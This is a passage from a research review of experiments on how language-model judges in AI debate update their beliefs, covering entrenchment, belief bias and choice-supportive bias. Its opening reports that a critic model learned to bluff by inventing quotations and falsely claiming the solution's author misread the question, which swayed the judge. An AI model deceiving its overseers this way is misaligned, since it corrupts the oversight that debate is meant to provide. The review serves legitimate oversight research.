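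Having no prior answer to defend makes a judge easier to correct, but the weakened judge's dependence also made it easier to fool. In the version without a reply, the critic learned to bluff, often by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that its author had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed.

In these experiments, the researchers came closest to finding entrenchment when they used the answer key to train only the critic. In one version, they rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do so reasonably well. In another, they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. Evidently, the critic could learn which solutions were wrong but had difficulty learning to convince the judge.

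Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too stubborn to change its initial assessment. The rules of the debate may also have contributed. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, even if the reasoning was flawed. Exposing a flaw therefore didn't show whether the answer was correct, and the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself. In that case, it would have relied on its own answer because the task required it.

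The researchers took eight independent verdicts on each debate. Taking eight more on each solution alone, before the critic spoke, would help to separate these possibilities. If the judge is inconsistent, these early verdicts should often disagree with one another. If it tends to stick to its early verdict, the critic should fail mainly where the eight are unanimous and wrong. To tell bias from confidence, the researchers would also need to check whether equally strong critiques have more effect when they support the judge's early verdict.

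## Tests of belief updating outside debate

How a model updates its beliefs is hard to measure in a debate because nobody controls the strength of the arguments. Some researchers therefore test models outside debate, recording how a model's answers change across many questions as the model gets new evidence. In some experiments the model finds the evidence itself, and in others the researchers supply it.

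### Looking for evidence and reading it

"Confirmation bias" can mean looking mainly for evidence that would support one's view, or giving too much weight to evidence that does. A judge that only reads a transcript can show just the second kind, because the debaters have already chosen the evidence.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tested how models look for evidence, using a puzzle the psychologist Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6, and tries to find the rule by proposing other triples and hearing whether they fit. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12. If the rule is actually "any increasing numbers", the answer will be yes even though the guess is wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess.

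The researchers tested eleven combinations of model and reasoning mode on 80 such puzzles each. Most of the triples the models proposed fitted their current guess. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, it proposed about seven triples that fitted its guess for every one that didn't, and it found the rule in 41% of puzzles. Prompting it to make each triple the opposite of the last one in some respect cut this ratio to about two to one and raised success to 61%. Across the six models that reasoned first, two prompts of this kind raised average success from 42% to 56%. Among the five that answered immediately, one prompt raised average success from 19% to 25% and the other lowered it to 13%.

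Testing cases that fit a guess is not always a mistake, because it can refute the guess if the real rule is narrower. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, but most of their hidden rules were broad.

In a debate, the opponent does this kind of searching. If Alice's rule is wrong, Bob has an incentive to find a triple that breaks it, so a judge that would never have thought of 1, 2, 3 can still reach the right verdict if it reads Bob's evidence fairly. The judge's own search matters more when the judge can question the debaters, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, or when it reasons at length before its verdict and so chooses what to consider.

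### Reasoning alone and debating a copy

He and colleagues used their Martingale Score to test six models from 2024 and early 2025 on three kinds of question. The first were forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket. The second were about opinions from ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite counter-arguments to their views. For the third, the model decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given the abstract, the reviews and the authors' replies.

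The model either reasoned step by step alone or debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o acted as the observer, and a positive score again points to entrenchment. The researchers also compared three prompts: one with no special instructions, a critical-thinking prompt that told the model to be cautious about reinforcing existing beliefs, and a one-sided prompt that told it to give only arguments for the existing belief. The table gives averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's individual scores.

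| Questions | Alone, no prompt | Alone, critical | Alone, one-sided | Debate, no prompt | Debate, critical | Debate, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.06 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| ChangeMyView | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Paper review | +0.09 | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.12 | +0.16 | +0.14 |

When models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. Without a special prompt, the scores ranged from 0.002 for GPT-4o on forecasting to 0.142 for Llama 4 Scout on ChangeMyView. Each score is for a single step of reasoning, so small scores can add up. A score of 0.03 at every step would widen the gap between two starting beliefs by about a third over ten steps.

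In the forecasting debates, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. In the paper-review debates, all 18 were positive and 11 were significantly above zero. He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall. On paper reviews, however, the score was higher in debate than in solitary reasoning in 13 of 18 comparisons.

Debate might help with forecasting because the copy has to look for opposing considerations that a model reasoning alone would skip. But the lower scores could also come from the speakers taking turns. If the observer's estimate rises whenever the "yes" side speaks and falls whenever the "no" side does, high estimates will tend to be followed by drops, which lowers the score. If estimates vary between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, a regular ten-point swing between turns would lower the score by about 0.05,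 roughly the whole difference between debating and reasoning alone. There could therefore be some entrenchment even when the score is near zero.

### What survives the calibration problem

A positive score doesn't prove bias, because the starting beliefs may have been too cautious. This is a real possibility here, since the first estimate was GPT-4o's impression of the question before any reasoning, not the tested model's belief.

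The way GPT-4o received the reasoning could also have raised the scores. The prompt printed in the paper shows it all the steps at once and asks for an estimate at each, based only on the steps so far. But GPT-4o can already see the conclusion. If that influences its early estimates, they will lean towards the conclusion and the slope will be positive. Random error can't explain the positive scores, because it lowers them.

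The link between predictable belief changes and accuracy is better evidence of a real fault. He and colleagues measured forecasting accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Always saying 50% earns 0.25. Models reasoning alone did slightly better than 0.25 when their Martingale Score was near zero and slightly worse when it was about 0.04. If the models' growing confidence had been justified, it should have made them more accurate, but forecasts were worse in the set-ups where beliefs moved more predictably. This comparison therefore holds despite the calibration problem. He and colleagues also say that entrenchment caused the loss of accuracy, but their evidence is a correlation, even though they controlled for the model, prompt and type of reasoning.

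The effect of the one-sided prompt on forecasting also holds up. With the same questions and observer, the prompt doubled the average score for models reasoning alone, from 0.03 to 0.06, which is how a measure of entrenchment should respond.

On paper reviews, the same prompt lowered the average from 0.09 to zero, and three of the six models had negative scores. The score is hard to accept as a measure of entrenchment there if it falls when models argue only for what they already believe. It may have fallen because the model's opinion of a paper often differed from GPT-4o's first impression, so a model that stuck to its own opinion pulled GPT-4o away from its starting point.

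These results cast doubt on the claim that models are more entrenched on matters of judgement than on forecasts. The paper gives an average score of 0.086 for solitary reasoning about paper reviews, but this matches the average of the absolute scores. The signed average is 0.057. He and colleagues also found no link between the score and accuracy on paper reviews, which they attribute to noisy acceptance decisions. ChangeMyView has no correct answers to compare with.

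The critical-thinking prompt had no statistically significant overall effect. For models reasoning alone, it reduced the average forecasting score by about 0.01 and hardly changed the other two. He and colleagues suggest that training had already given the models most of what such a prompt could add.

### Evidence chosen by the researcher

If the researcher supplies the evidence, the model can't favour its own view by choosing what to consider. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) used 240 everyday situations, each with a conclusion, a sentence that makes it more likely and one that makes it less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water festival nearby makes rain less likely. The stated probability moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points in all 15 combinations of model and settings, which included recent models such as Claude Sonnet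 5.5.

Models therefore respond to ordinary evidence, but nobody knows how much they should have updated, and Jhang makes no claim about that. The measure also averages the effects of the strengthening and weakening sentences, so it can't show whether a sentence had more effect when it agreed with the model's first answer.

The experiment found that models often start at 0% or 100%, which complicates tests of belief updating. Evidence that supports their view can't move them any further, so only opposing evidence can have an effect, and a naive comparison of the two would make such a model look too willing to abandon its view. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the share of extreme answers fell in every set-up, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points.

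The effect of evidence also depends on how it is introduced. Models moved less when the new sentence began with "Someone said that" than when the prompt presented it as something the model had learned. The difference was 2 to 9 points in the 13 set-ups where it was statistically significant. Everything in a debate is someone's statement, so a judge should probably move less than these models did when they took the evidence as fact, and a small change after a debater's unsupported statement is not a sign of entrenchment.

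Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used changes in human forecasts on Metaculus as the standard for how much a model should change its own. They collected 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item and asked six small models for a forecast with and without the news. The models often changed their forecasts in the right direction, but generally by too little.

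This comparison probably makes the models look less responsive than they were, because the human forecasts could reflect everything that happened between when the question opened and when the news item appeared, while the models saw only a short snippet of one article. In any case, moving too little in both directions counts as sluggishness rather than entrenchment.

### Updates with a known answer

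In logic puzzles, unlike most arguments, the researcher can know exactly how each new fact should affect the answer. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated puzzles in which general rules hold unless something more specific overrides them. They used invented words so that models couldn't answer from memory.

In a puzzle of this kind, the model might read that a zibber is a tool, that tools are generally made of titanium, and that titanium things are generally kept indoors. Is the zibber kept indoors? The rules support "yes". The next fact might be one of these:

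- The zibber is made of titanium. This strengthens the conclusion, and the answer is still "yes".
- The zibber is blue. This has no effect.
- The zibber is not made of titanium. This breaks the chain of rules, and the answer changes to "no".

The puzzle then adds more facts, sometimes from two experts, one more reliable than the other. After each fact, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown", and then says whether the fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

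Sadhu and colleagues scored confirmation bias in cases where the model had just answered "yes", by subtracting its accuracy after weakening facts from its accuracy after strengthening ones. They did the same for puzzles about inheritance, in which properties pass from a category to its subcategories unless something blocks them. The difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and puzzle type that they could test. The table gives some of the results for the puzzles about general rules. Its last column shows what they call anchoring. It covers cases in which the correct answer changed between the start and the end, and gives the share in which the model finished with its original answer, which was now wrong.

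| Model | Right after strengthening fact | Right after weakening fact | Recognised weakening fact | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 64.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, immediate answer | 97.6% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 85.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 95.4% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 97.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 88.1% | 87.3% | 70.8% | 3.2% |

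GPT-5.1 has a very large gap, at 93.5 points, but a bias towards agreeable evidence is only one possible explanation. After a strengthening fact, the model only has to repeat "yes" to be right. A model that never changed its answer would therefore be right after every strengthening fact and wrong after every weakening one, which is the largest possible gap. A model that always said "yes" would have the same gap. To rule out these other explanations, the researchers would need cases in which the model had answered "no" and the next fact supported "yes", but their scoring leaves these out.

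GPT-5-mini was right after only 20.3% of weakening facts, although it recognised 95.4% of them and almost never finished with its original answer when that had become wrong. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to change its answer despite recognising the evidence against it. More probably, it often changed from "yes" to "unknown", which counts as a mistake but not as anchoring. "Unknown" is a sensible answer to some of these puzzles, since a zibber that isn't made of titanium might be kept indoors for some other reason. Llama-3.1-70B also often answered "unknown", so its low accuracy may have the same cause.

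GPT-5.1 and the immediate-answer version of Qwen3-32B anchored in over 40% of the relevant cases, so they are more likely to be truly favoring their earlier answers. But the instructions allowed only a one-word answer. When Qwen3-32B could reason first, its gap fell from 67 points to less than one, and it anchored in only 3.2% of cases. Debate judges often reason before they give a verdict, so they may behave more like Qwen3-32B with reasoning.

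The gaps also varied with the type of puzzle and the order of the questions. In the inheritance puzzles, GPT-5.1's gap fell to 25 points and GPT-5-mini's almost to zero. On the puzzles about general rules, Gemma-4-26B, another model that barely anchored, had no gap when it gave its answer before assessing the new fact, but a 26-point gap when it assessed the fact first. A single low score is therefore not enough to conclude that a model is unbiased.

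### New facts and new rules

Developers use language models to judge whether a chatbot request is safe to answer, and these judges have strong views from their training. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 of them responded to explanations of unfamiliar terms and to definitions of safety that differed from the usual ones.

The first test used 194 requests containing slang or references from after July 2024, near the end of many of the judges' training data. For example, "learn Chinese" had become an insult to athletes, implying that they would have to move to a weaker league in China. Explaining the slang or reference in each request raised the judges' average F1 score by about 0.06, or 10%. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe requests a judge catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Explanations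 taken from other requests had little effect on accuracy, so the judges weren't just reacting to extra text.

The same kind of help made no consistent difference to 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of these requests, and changed them about half as often as they did on the newer slang. They also changed their verdicts more often when a request contained rarer words. Alloula and colleagues conclude that judges use context only when their priors are weak. An unbiased judge would behave in much the same way, because explanations of most common terms would repeat information it already had.

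The judges responded much less to new definitions of safety. One definition made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sex unsafe. A stricter one made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a request for help. Following the new definitions would have changed over 15% of verdicts on the requests in the four languages, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the usual definition also left their accuracy almost unchanged, so they had probably been relying on their training.

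The judges were generally able to follow instructions. When Alloula and colleagues defined any mention of a ball sport as unsafe, most judges correctly classified over 95% of texts about sports and other harmless subjects. But when this definition required them to call a dangerous request safe, the Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of cases wrong.

The researchers then removed the word "safety" and asked the judges to sort requests into categories 1 and 2 under the same definitions. This made the judges more than twice as likely to change their verdicts in response to the new definitions. On the multilingual requests, accuracy under the self-harm and sex definition rose from 57.5% to 68.1%, but the new prompt also spelled out which category applied to each topic, so clearer rules may account for some of the gain. The additional changes did not always improve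 accuracy. When the judges assessed chatbots' replies as well as the requests, accuracy under the stricter definition fell from 68.4% to 49.4%.

Ignoring a definition is different from misjudging evidence, because a definition specifies what the judge should decide and is not evidence for a belief. Still, the result is a reason for caution about experiments that induce beliefs through instructions. Carro and colleagues' judges readily adopted false beliefs about obscure technologies, while these judges mostly kept to their own idea of safety. The effect of an instruction seems to depend on how strongly training has fixed the model's prior answer, so results with induced beliefs may not apply to beliefs a judge already has.

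## Experiments on how model judges score arguments they agree with

Researchers can test a judge for biased assimilation without running a full debate. They keep the quality of an argument fixed, vary whether the judge is likely to agree with it, and compare the scores.

### Belief bias

Psychologists use the term belief bias for accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable, or rejecting it because the conclusion is not. For example:

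- All flowers need water.
- Roses need water.
- Therefore, roses are flowers.

All three statements are true, but the third doesn't follow from the other two. The same reasoning would prove that mice are insects, because all insects need oxygen and so do mice.

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 short arguments of this kind and asked only whether the conclusion followed. The models were on average 10.8 points more accurate when the conclusion's validity matched its believability than when the two conflicted. Twelve of the 14 models were more accurate when the two matched.

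Much of that gap probably has nothing to do with belief. The paper's totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the first group were invalid, but only 20 of the 78 in the second. A model that labelled every argument invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, whether or not it agreed with the conclusions. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, 46.9 points, and behaved much like this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. Using each model's published precision and recall to correct for how readily it accepted conclusions in general cuts the average gap to about 4 points.

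Four of the strongest models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had gaps below 2 points even without this correction, because they judged almost every argument correctly. But they were judging whether a conclusion follows, which has a definite answer. A debate judge usually has to decide how strong an argument is, which leaves more room for its own opinions.

### Scoring single sentences

For *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims, which included matters of opinion, misinformation and harmful claims. The arguments on the two sides of each claim had matching structures. Language models then rated each argument's persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

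The simplest arguments were one-sentence assertions with no support. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a score of 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Human raters gave both a 1, since neither offers evidence.

For harmful claims, the average gap between the scores for an assertion and its denial ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. The largest gap in any condition was 3.4 points, when the small model Tulu 3 rated misinformation. Zahraei and colleagues also found that a bare assertion the model agreed with could outscore a well-made argument for the other side, which in a debate would let the weaker argument win.

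Disbelief may not be the only cause. The model that rated the bleach claim called it dangerous as well as unfounded, and safety training teaches models to condemn such claims. However, Tulu 3 had a larger gap for misinformation than for harmful claims, so disapproval of harm is unlikely to be the full explanation.

Zahraei and colleagues also examined the explanations eight models gave when they scored a bare assertion at 5 or more out of 7. In 1% of these cases, the explanation cited specific studies that the assertion had not mentioned. In 11%, it appealed to unnamed experts or a scientific consensus. In the other 88%, it noted that the argument lacked evidence, but the model still gave a high score. For instance, one model gave a 6 to the statement that nobody can tell a person's sexual orientation from their looks or behaviour. Its explanation noted the lack of evidence but called the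 statement a clear and generally accepted truth.

The 88% is a share of the bare assertions that received high scores, not of all the models' ratings. A model's stated reasons may also differ from the real cause of its score. Still, the admissions make it unlikely that the models overlooked the missing evidence.

The gap for harmful claims and misinformation persisted under all four prompts that Zahraei and colleagues tried, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. For the final version of Tulu 3, the gap stayed between 2.4 and 2.5 points on harmful claims and between 3.0 and 3.4 on misinformation. Similarly, Alloula and colleagues' safety judges mostly kept applying their original idea of safety when given a different one.

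The researchers add that telling models to set agreement aside made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions. An instruction with no effect would make it worse about half the time by chance, so the instructions probably did little in either direction.

The gap grew during training in Tulu 3, which is available at three stages. Its gap on misinformation was 2.44 points after the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It rose to 3.29 after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and was 3.14 after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zahraei and colleagues attribute this to the training data rather than the training method, but both changed from stage to stage, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

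### Debates with identical speeches

In a further test, Zahraei and colleagues used 100 pieces of misinformation and 100 harmful stereotypes. Two debaters gave speeches with the same structure, one for the true side and one for the false side, and a model scored them. The researchers swapped the speaking order, so a preference for the first or second speaker can't explain the results. In a similar test, models rated the quality of well-written essays that differed only in their conclusions.

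The table shows how many more points four judges gave to the acceptable side on harmful claims.

| Judge | Bare assertions | Essays | Debate speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The four judges had similar gaps on bare assertions but very different ones on debates. A judge's scores for single sentences therefore poorly predict how it will score complete speeches. The longer texts may have contained enough for OLMo and Llama to score them on their merits, while Gemma and GPT-4o-mini still reacted to the conclusion.

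A judge with a small gap in debates can still be biased in other tasks. In a fact-checking test, the models received an authoritative document that supported a claim they had learned to reject. By the researchers' measure, Llama-3.1-8B overrode the document in 89% of misinformation cases, compared with 39% for GPT-4o-mini.

Asking for reasons could also change a judge's behaviour substantially. When OLMo-3-7B had to explain its scores, the advantage it gave the true side in debates rose from 0.36 to 2.86 points, and its explanations referred to factual accuracy instead of the structure of the speeches. This fits the suspicion of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues that judges that reason at length follow their own reasoning and disregard the debaters'. But OLMo was the most extreme case. Across the essay, debate and fact-checking tests, asking for reasons increased the bias in only 40% of conditions.

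### Should a judge favour the truth?

A debate judge is supposed to pick the right answer, so an advantage for the true side may be good. If two speeches give equally strong reasons, an unbiased judge should keep its prior answer, and the true side wins if that answer is right. A judge that scored both speeches equally would have to choose at random, and training debaters against it would reward skilful lying.

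This is a good defence of the verdict, but not of every use of the scores. A judge that treats its own low mark for a speech as a further reason to reject the conclusion counts its prior twice. The defence also fails when the judge's prior answer is wrong, because the honest debater then gets the low mark. Those are the cases where debate is supposed to help.

The main comparisons can't show what happens in those cases, because they sort arguments by whether the claim is true or acceptable, and the model's beliefs usually match that sorting. Zahraei and colleagues therefore invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, so that there was no truth for the model to know. They trained one copy of OLMo-3-7B on 1,002 documents praising him and another on 836 documents criticising him, then asked for ratings of how persuasive arguments about him were.

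The copy trained on the praise rated simple positive statements about Anvik roughly 1.2 points higher than before, on average, and stronger arguments against him roughly 1.1 points lower. The copy trained on the criticism rated simple criticisms 1.3 points higher and simple praise 1.7 points lower. Because the two copies' ratings moved in opposite directions, the training can't merely have made the model rate everything higher or everything lower.

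Some individual ratings changed by as much as 6 points, the most the scale allows, as when the rating of a strong argument that Anvik had given a hateful speech fell from 7 to 1. But the model's ratings were erratic before this training. It had given 1 to the statement that Anvik is smart and 7 to the statement that he is compassionate, although it knew nothing about him and neither statement included evidence. The largest changes in ratings this noisy will exaggerate the effect, so the averages are a better guide.

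Zahraei and colleagues go too far when they say that using a fictional person entirely eliminates the objection about truth. The model had no way to know that Anvik was fictional, and a thousand documents praising him would give any reader some reason to think well of him. A judge trying to find the truth can only use what it believes. The experiment shows that a belief can change a judge's ratings whether or not the belief is true, which makes false beliefs dangerous. It doesn't show that the judge was wrong to use the belief if its task was to decide whether Anvik was a good man.

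The better reply to the objection is that the judge was supposed to rate persuasiveness, and even a correct belief about Anvik doesn't improve a sentence that gives no reasons. This is still somewhat ambiguous, since people may find a true claim more persuasive than a false one, and a model could be predicting their reaction. Telling models to judge only the rhetoric should have removed that ambiguity, but the gap in scores remained.

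Another possibility is that the training changed something simpler than a belief. The model saw the critical documents up to 500 times, so it may have learned to link Anvik's name with hostile words and to reward text that continued the pattern. Training a third copy on documents that repeat the same criticisms and convincingly refute them could test this. This copy should favour Anvik if the ratings depend on belief, but still favour the criticisms if they depend on familiar wording.

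### Grading against a supplied answer

Another way to address the objection about truth is to give the judge a task in which truth is explicitly irrelevant. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) showed 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate's answer, and asked them only to decide whether the candidate agreed with the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer.

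One question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The reference answer and the candidate answer were both Bing Russell, so the judge should have marked the candidate correct. Instead, its reasoning gave Shere Khan as the right answer, and it marked the candidate wrong.

Such mistakes were common. Across four sets of questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 points when the wrong references were random answers of the same type, and by 8 to 22 points when they were plausible. The random references may have lowered accuracy more because an absurd reference can look like a clerical error, which a grader could reasonably ignore.

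Lee and colleagues then told GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference. With random references, this reduced the loss on science questions from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points. But with plausible references, reasoning reduced the loss on all four sets of questions, in one case from 11 points to 2. Reasoning seems to have made GPT-4o more likely to overrule an obviously wrong reference, but better at following a plausible one.

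These losses come from cases where the judge was right and the reference was wrong. For debate, it matters more what happens when the judge is wrong and the reference is right. Lee and colleagues also selected questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference. When they replaced the reference with the judge's answer, accuracy barely changed. They conclude that judges can do the task when the reference agrees with what they believe. The result also means that judges had graded about equally well against the original reference, which contradicted their own answer.

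The judges may have had little confidence in these answers, or recognised the right answer once they saw it. Some of the disagreements were slight, such as "secularism" in place of "separationism". Even so, the result is encouraging for debate because it suggests that judges give up wrong answers more easily than right ones. Carro and colleagues' commercial judges showed the same pattern.

### Newer and larger models

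Most of the models that Zahraei and colleagues tested were small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and many date from 2024. Stronger judges may do better. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points when the reference was wrong. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering lost at most 14 points, while the ordinary version lost up to 49.

Size alone doesn't seem to help, though. DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger than the other open models in Zahraei and colleagues' results, yet its gap of 2.51 points on harmful claims was among the highest. Its predecessor, V3.1, was right on 96% of Poddar and colleagues' logic problems, so being good at logic evidently doesn't stop a model from giving high marks to an unsupported sentence.

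*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when grading answers, but it suggests that the problem may grow with capability, because GPT-5.2's performance fell the most on one measure when the supplied text conflicted with its knowledge. That measure does not appear to come from grading, so it can't show which way GPT-5.2 would lean as a judge.

### From scores to changes of mind

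Zahraei and colleagues never recorded a judge's answer both before and after it read an argument. Bardolph and Coulson's experiment with students showed that a low score for an opposing argument doesn't prove the argument had no effect.

Model judges can also be easy to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that can process both images and text. The judges accepted answers they had otherwise called definitely incorrect 36% to 39% of the time when a plausible explanation was attached, and 10% of the time when the explanation gave no reasons. Explanations written to persuade worked no better on average than ordinary ones. Two of the newest judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became more likely to reject wrong answers that came with explanations.

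These judges were shown only one side, so the results don't rule out biased assimilation. But they make it implausible that most model judges keep their first answer no matter what they are shown.

Quality ratings may not predict which arguments win. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. Yet a model judge that compared arguments in pairs rated those that contradicted the debaters' beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. This finding concerns the debaters' beliefs, so it can't show whether the judge favoured arguments it agreed with.

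A researcher could use the invented person, Anvik, to connect judges' scores with their changes of mind. The researcher could train one copy of a judge to admire Anvik and another to despise him, then give both the same debate about something he allegedly did. The debaters would rely on records that both judges could check, so neither would have good reason to distrust the evidence. Each judge would state the probability that he did it before the debate and after each argument. Unbiased judges could start far apart, but each argument should change their log-odds by about the same amount. If each judge instead moved further in response to arguments for its own side, that would be direct evidence of biased assimilation.

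## Experiments that show, hide or challenge an earlier verdict

A judge that answers a question before a debate may stick to its answer for two reasons. It may still judge the answer to be correct, or seeing the answer earlier in the conversation may push it to stay consistent. These reasons are hard to separate in people, who remember what they said. With a language model, a researcher can delete the answer from the conversation and ask again.

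### Hiding the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) showed, hid and challenged a model's earlier answers to questions about the latitude of cities. The model, which was Google's Gemma 3 12B in most of the experiments, first chose between two latitudes. It then read advice attributed to a second model, along with that model's stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. The researchers had invented the second model and wrote its advice to agree with the first answer, oppose it or leave the question open. They set its stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and "xx" replaced that answer in the other half.

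The model never changed its answer when it could see that answer and received no advice, but the published averages imply that it changed about 12% of the time when the answer was hidden. So it repeated its answer mainly because it still favoured it, and seeing the answer prevented changes in the remaining 12% or so of cases.

Seeing the answer had a larger effect on confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues measured from the probabilities the model assigned to the two options. It raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. The model had no good reason for this increase, because it had given the answer without any written reasoning and could work out the same probabilities again from the question. An increase would be easier to justify in a judge that had reasoned at length before its first verdict, because the verdict would sum up work that the judge might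 not repeat.

When advice contradicted their first answer, models also switched less often if that answer was visible. Gemma 3 12B switched 85.0% of the time when the answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. The rates were 73.8% and 39.2% for the larger Gemma 3 27B, and 81.8% and 36.2% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4o, which switched 87.9% of the time when the answer was hidden and 83.8% when it was visible, even though it almost never abandoned a visible answer without advice.

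The researchers ran three further tests to find out why a visible answer has this effect:

- **Copying.** The model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, but its own answer only 8.8% of the time. It was therefore rereading the question. This task was very easy, though, and a model might not notice a wrong answer planted in a hard question.
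- **Trusting the prompt over memory.** The researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so the model no longer had to rely on memory. It still changed its mind less often when it saw its answer (17.2%) than when it didn't (33.2%).
- **Ownership.** The researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with changes in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

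Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model tends to stay consistent with its own earlier answer, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. The third test is good evidence for this, but its prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which could have made that model's answer easier to ignore.

Choosing an option may also change how a model describes it. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues had 19 models choose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits, and then interpret the neutral traits. Most models described those of the chosen candidate favourably or neutrally, and all described those of the rejected candidate unfavourably. The bias grew when the prompt implied that the model controlled the decision. But this test did not hide the choice, so a model may have described a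 candidate favourably because it had chosen them or because it had liked them from the start.

### Too much weight on disagreement

In the same experiment, Kumaran and colleagues found that the models switched answers too readily when the advice opposed them. If an adviser is right 60% of the time, its disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 against the model's answer, so an unbiased model would switch only if its confidence was below 60%. Advice that is right 50% of the time carries no information and should never change the model's answer.

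The table shows what Gemma 3 12B did when its first answer was hidden. The third column gives the confidence at which it switched half the time, and the last gives the likelihood ratio that would justify switching at that confidence.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Correct likelihood ratio | Confidence at which the model switched half the time | Likelihood ratio this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 77% | 3.3 |
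| 60% | 1.5 | 92% | 11.5 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 96% | 24 |

Below these levels the model nearly always switched, and above them it quickly became unlikely to switch. Averaged over all the advisers, opposing advice changed its confidence by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice changed it by 1.10 times as much. The calculation assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated, although the prompt described them as trained on the same data. Shared training doesn't justify the excessive response to opposing advice. The advisers in the table were less accurate than the model, and if they also tended to make the same mistakes, their disagreement would be an even weaker reason to switch.

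When the model can see its first answer and someone opposes that answer, the two biases have opposite effects. The next table shows how many percentage points each model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the level Bayes' rule requires.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0 | −8 | −15 |
| None | Visible | +21 | +14 | +14 |
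| Agrees | Hidden | +5 | +3 | −2 |
| Agrees | Visible | +9 | +7 | +5 |
| Opposes | Hidden | −30 | −34 | −31 |
| Opposes | Visible | +9 | +1 | −25 |

Gemma 3 27B looks almost perfectly calibrated on average when it can see its answer and the advice opposes it. This is because two errors nearly cancel: the model gains unwarranted confidence from having answered, then loses too much because of the disagreement. A researcher who tested only that condition would find no bias. Testing only the condition in the second row would suggest that the model is entrenched, while testing only the fifth would suggest that it gives in to opposing advice.

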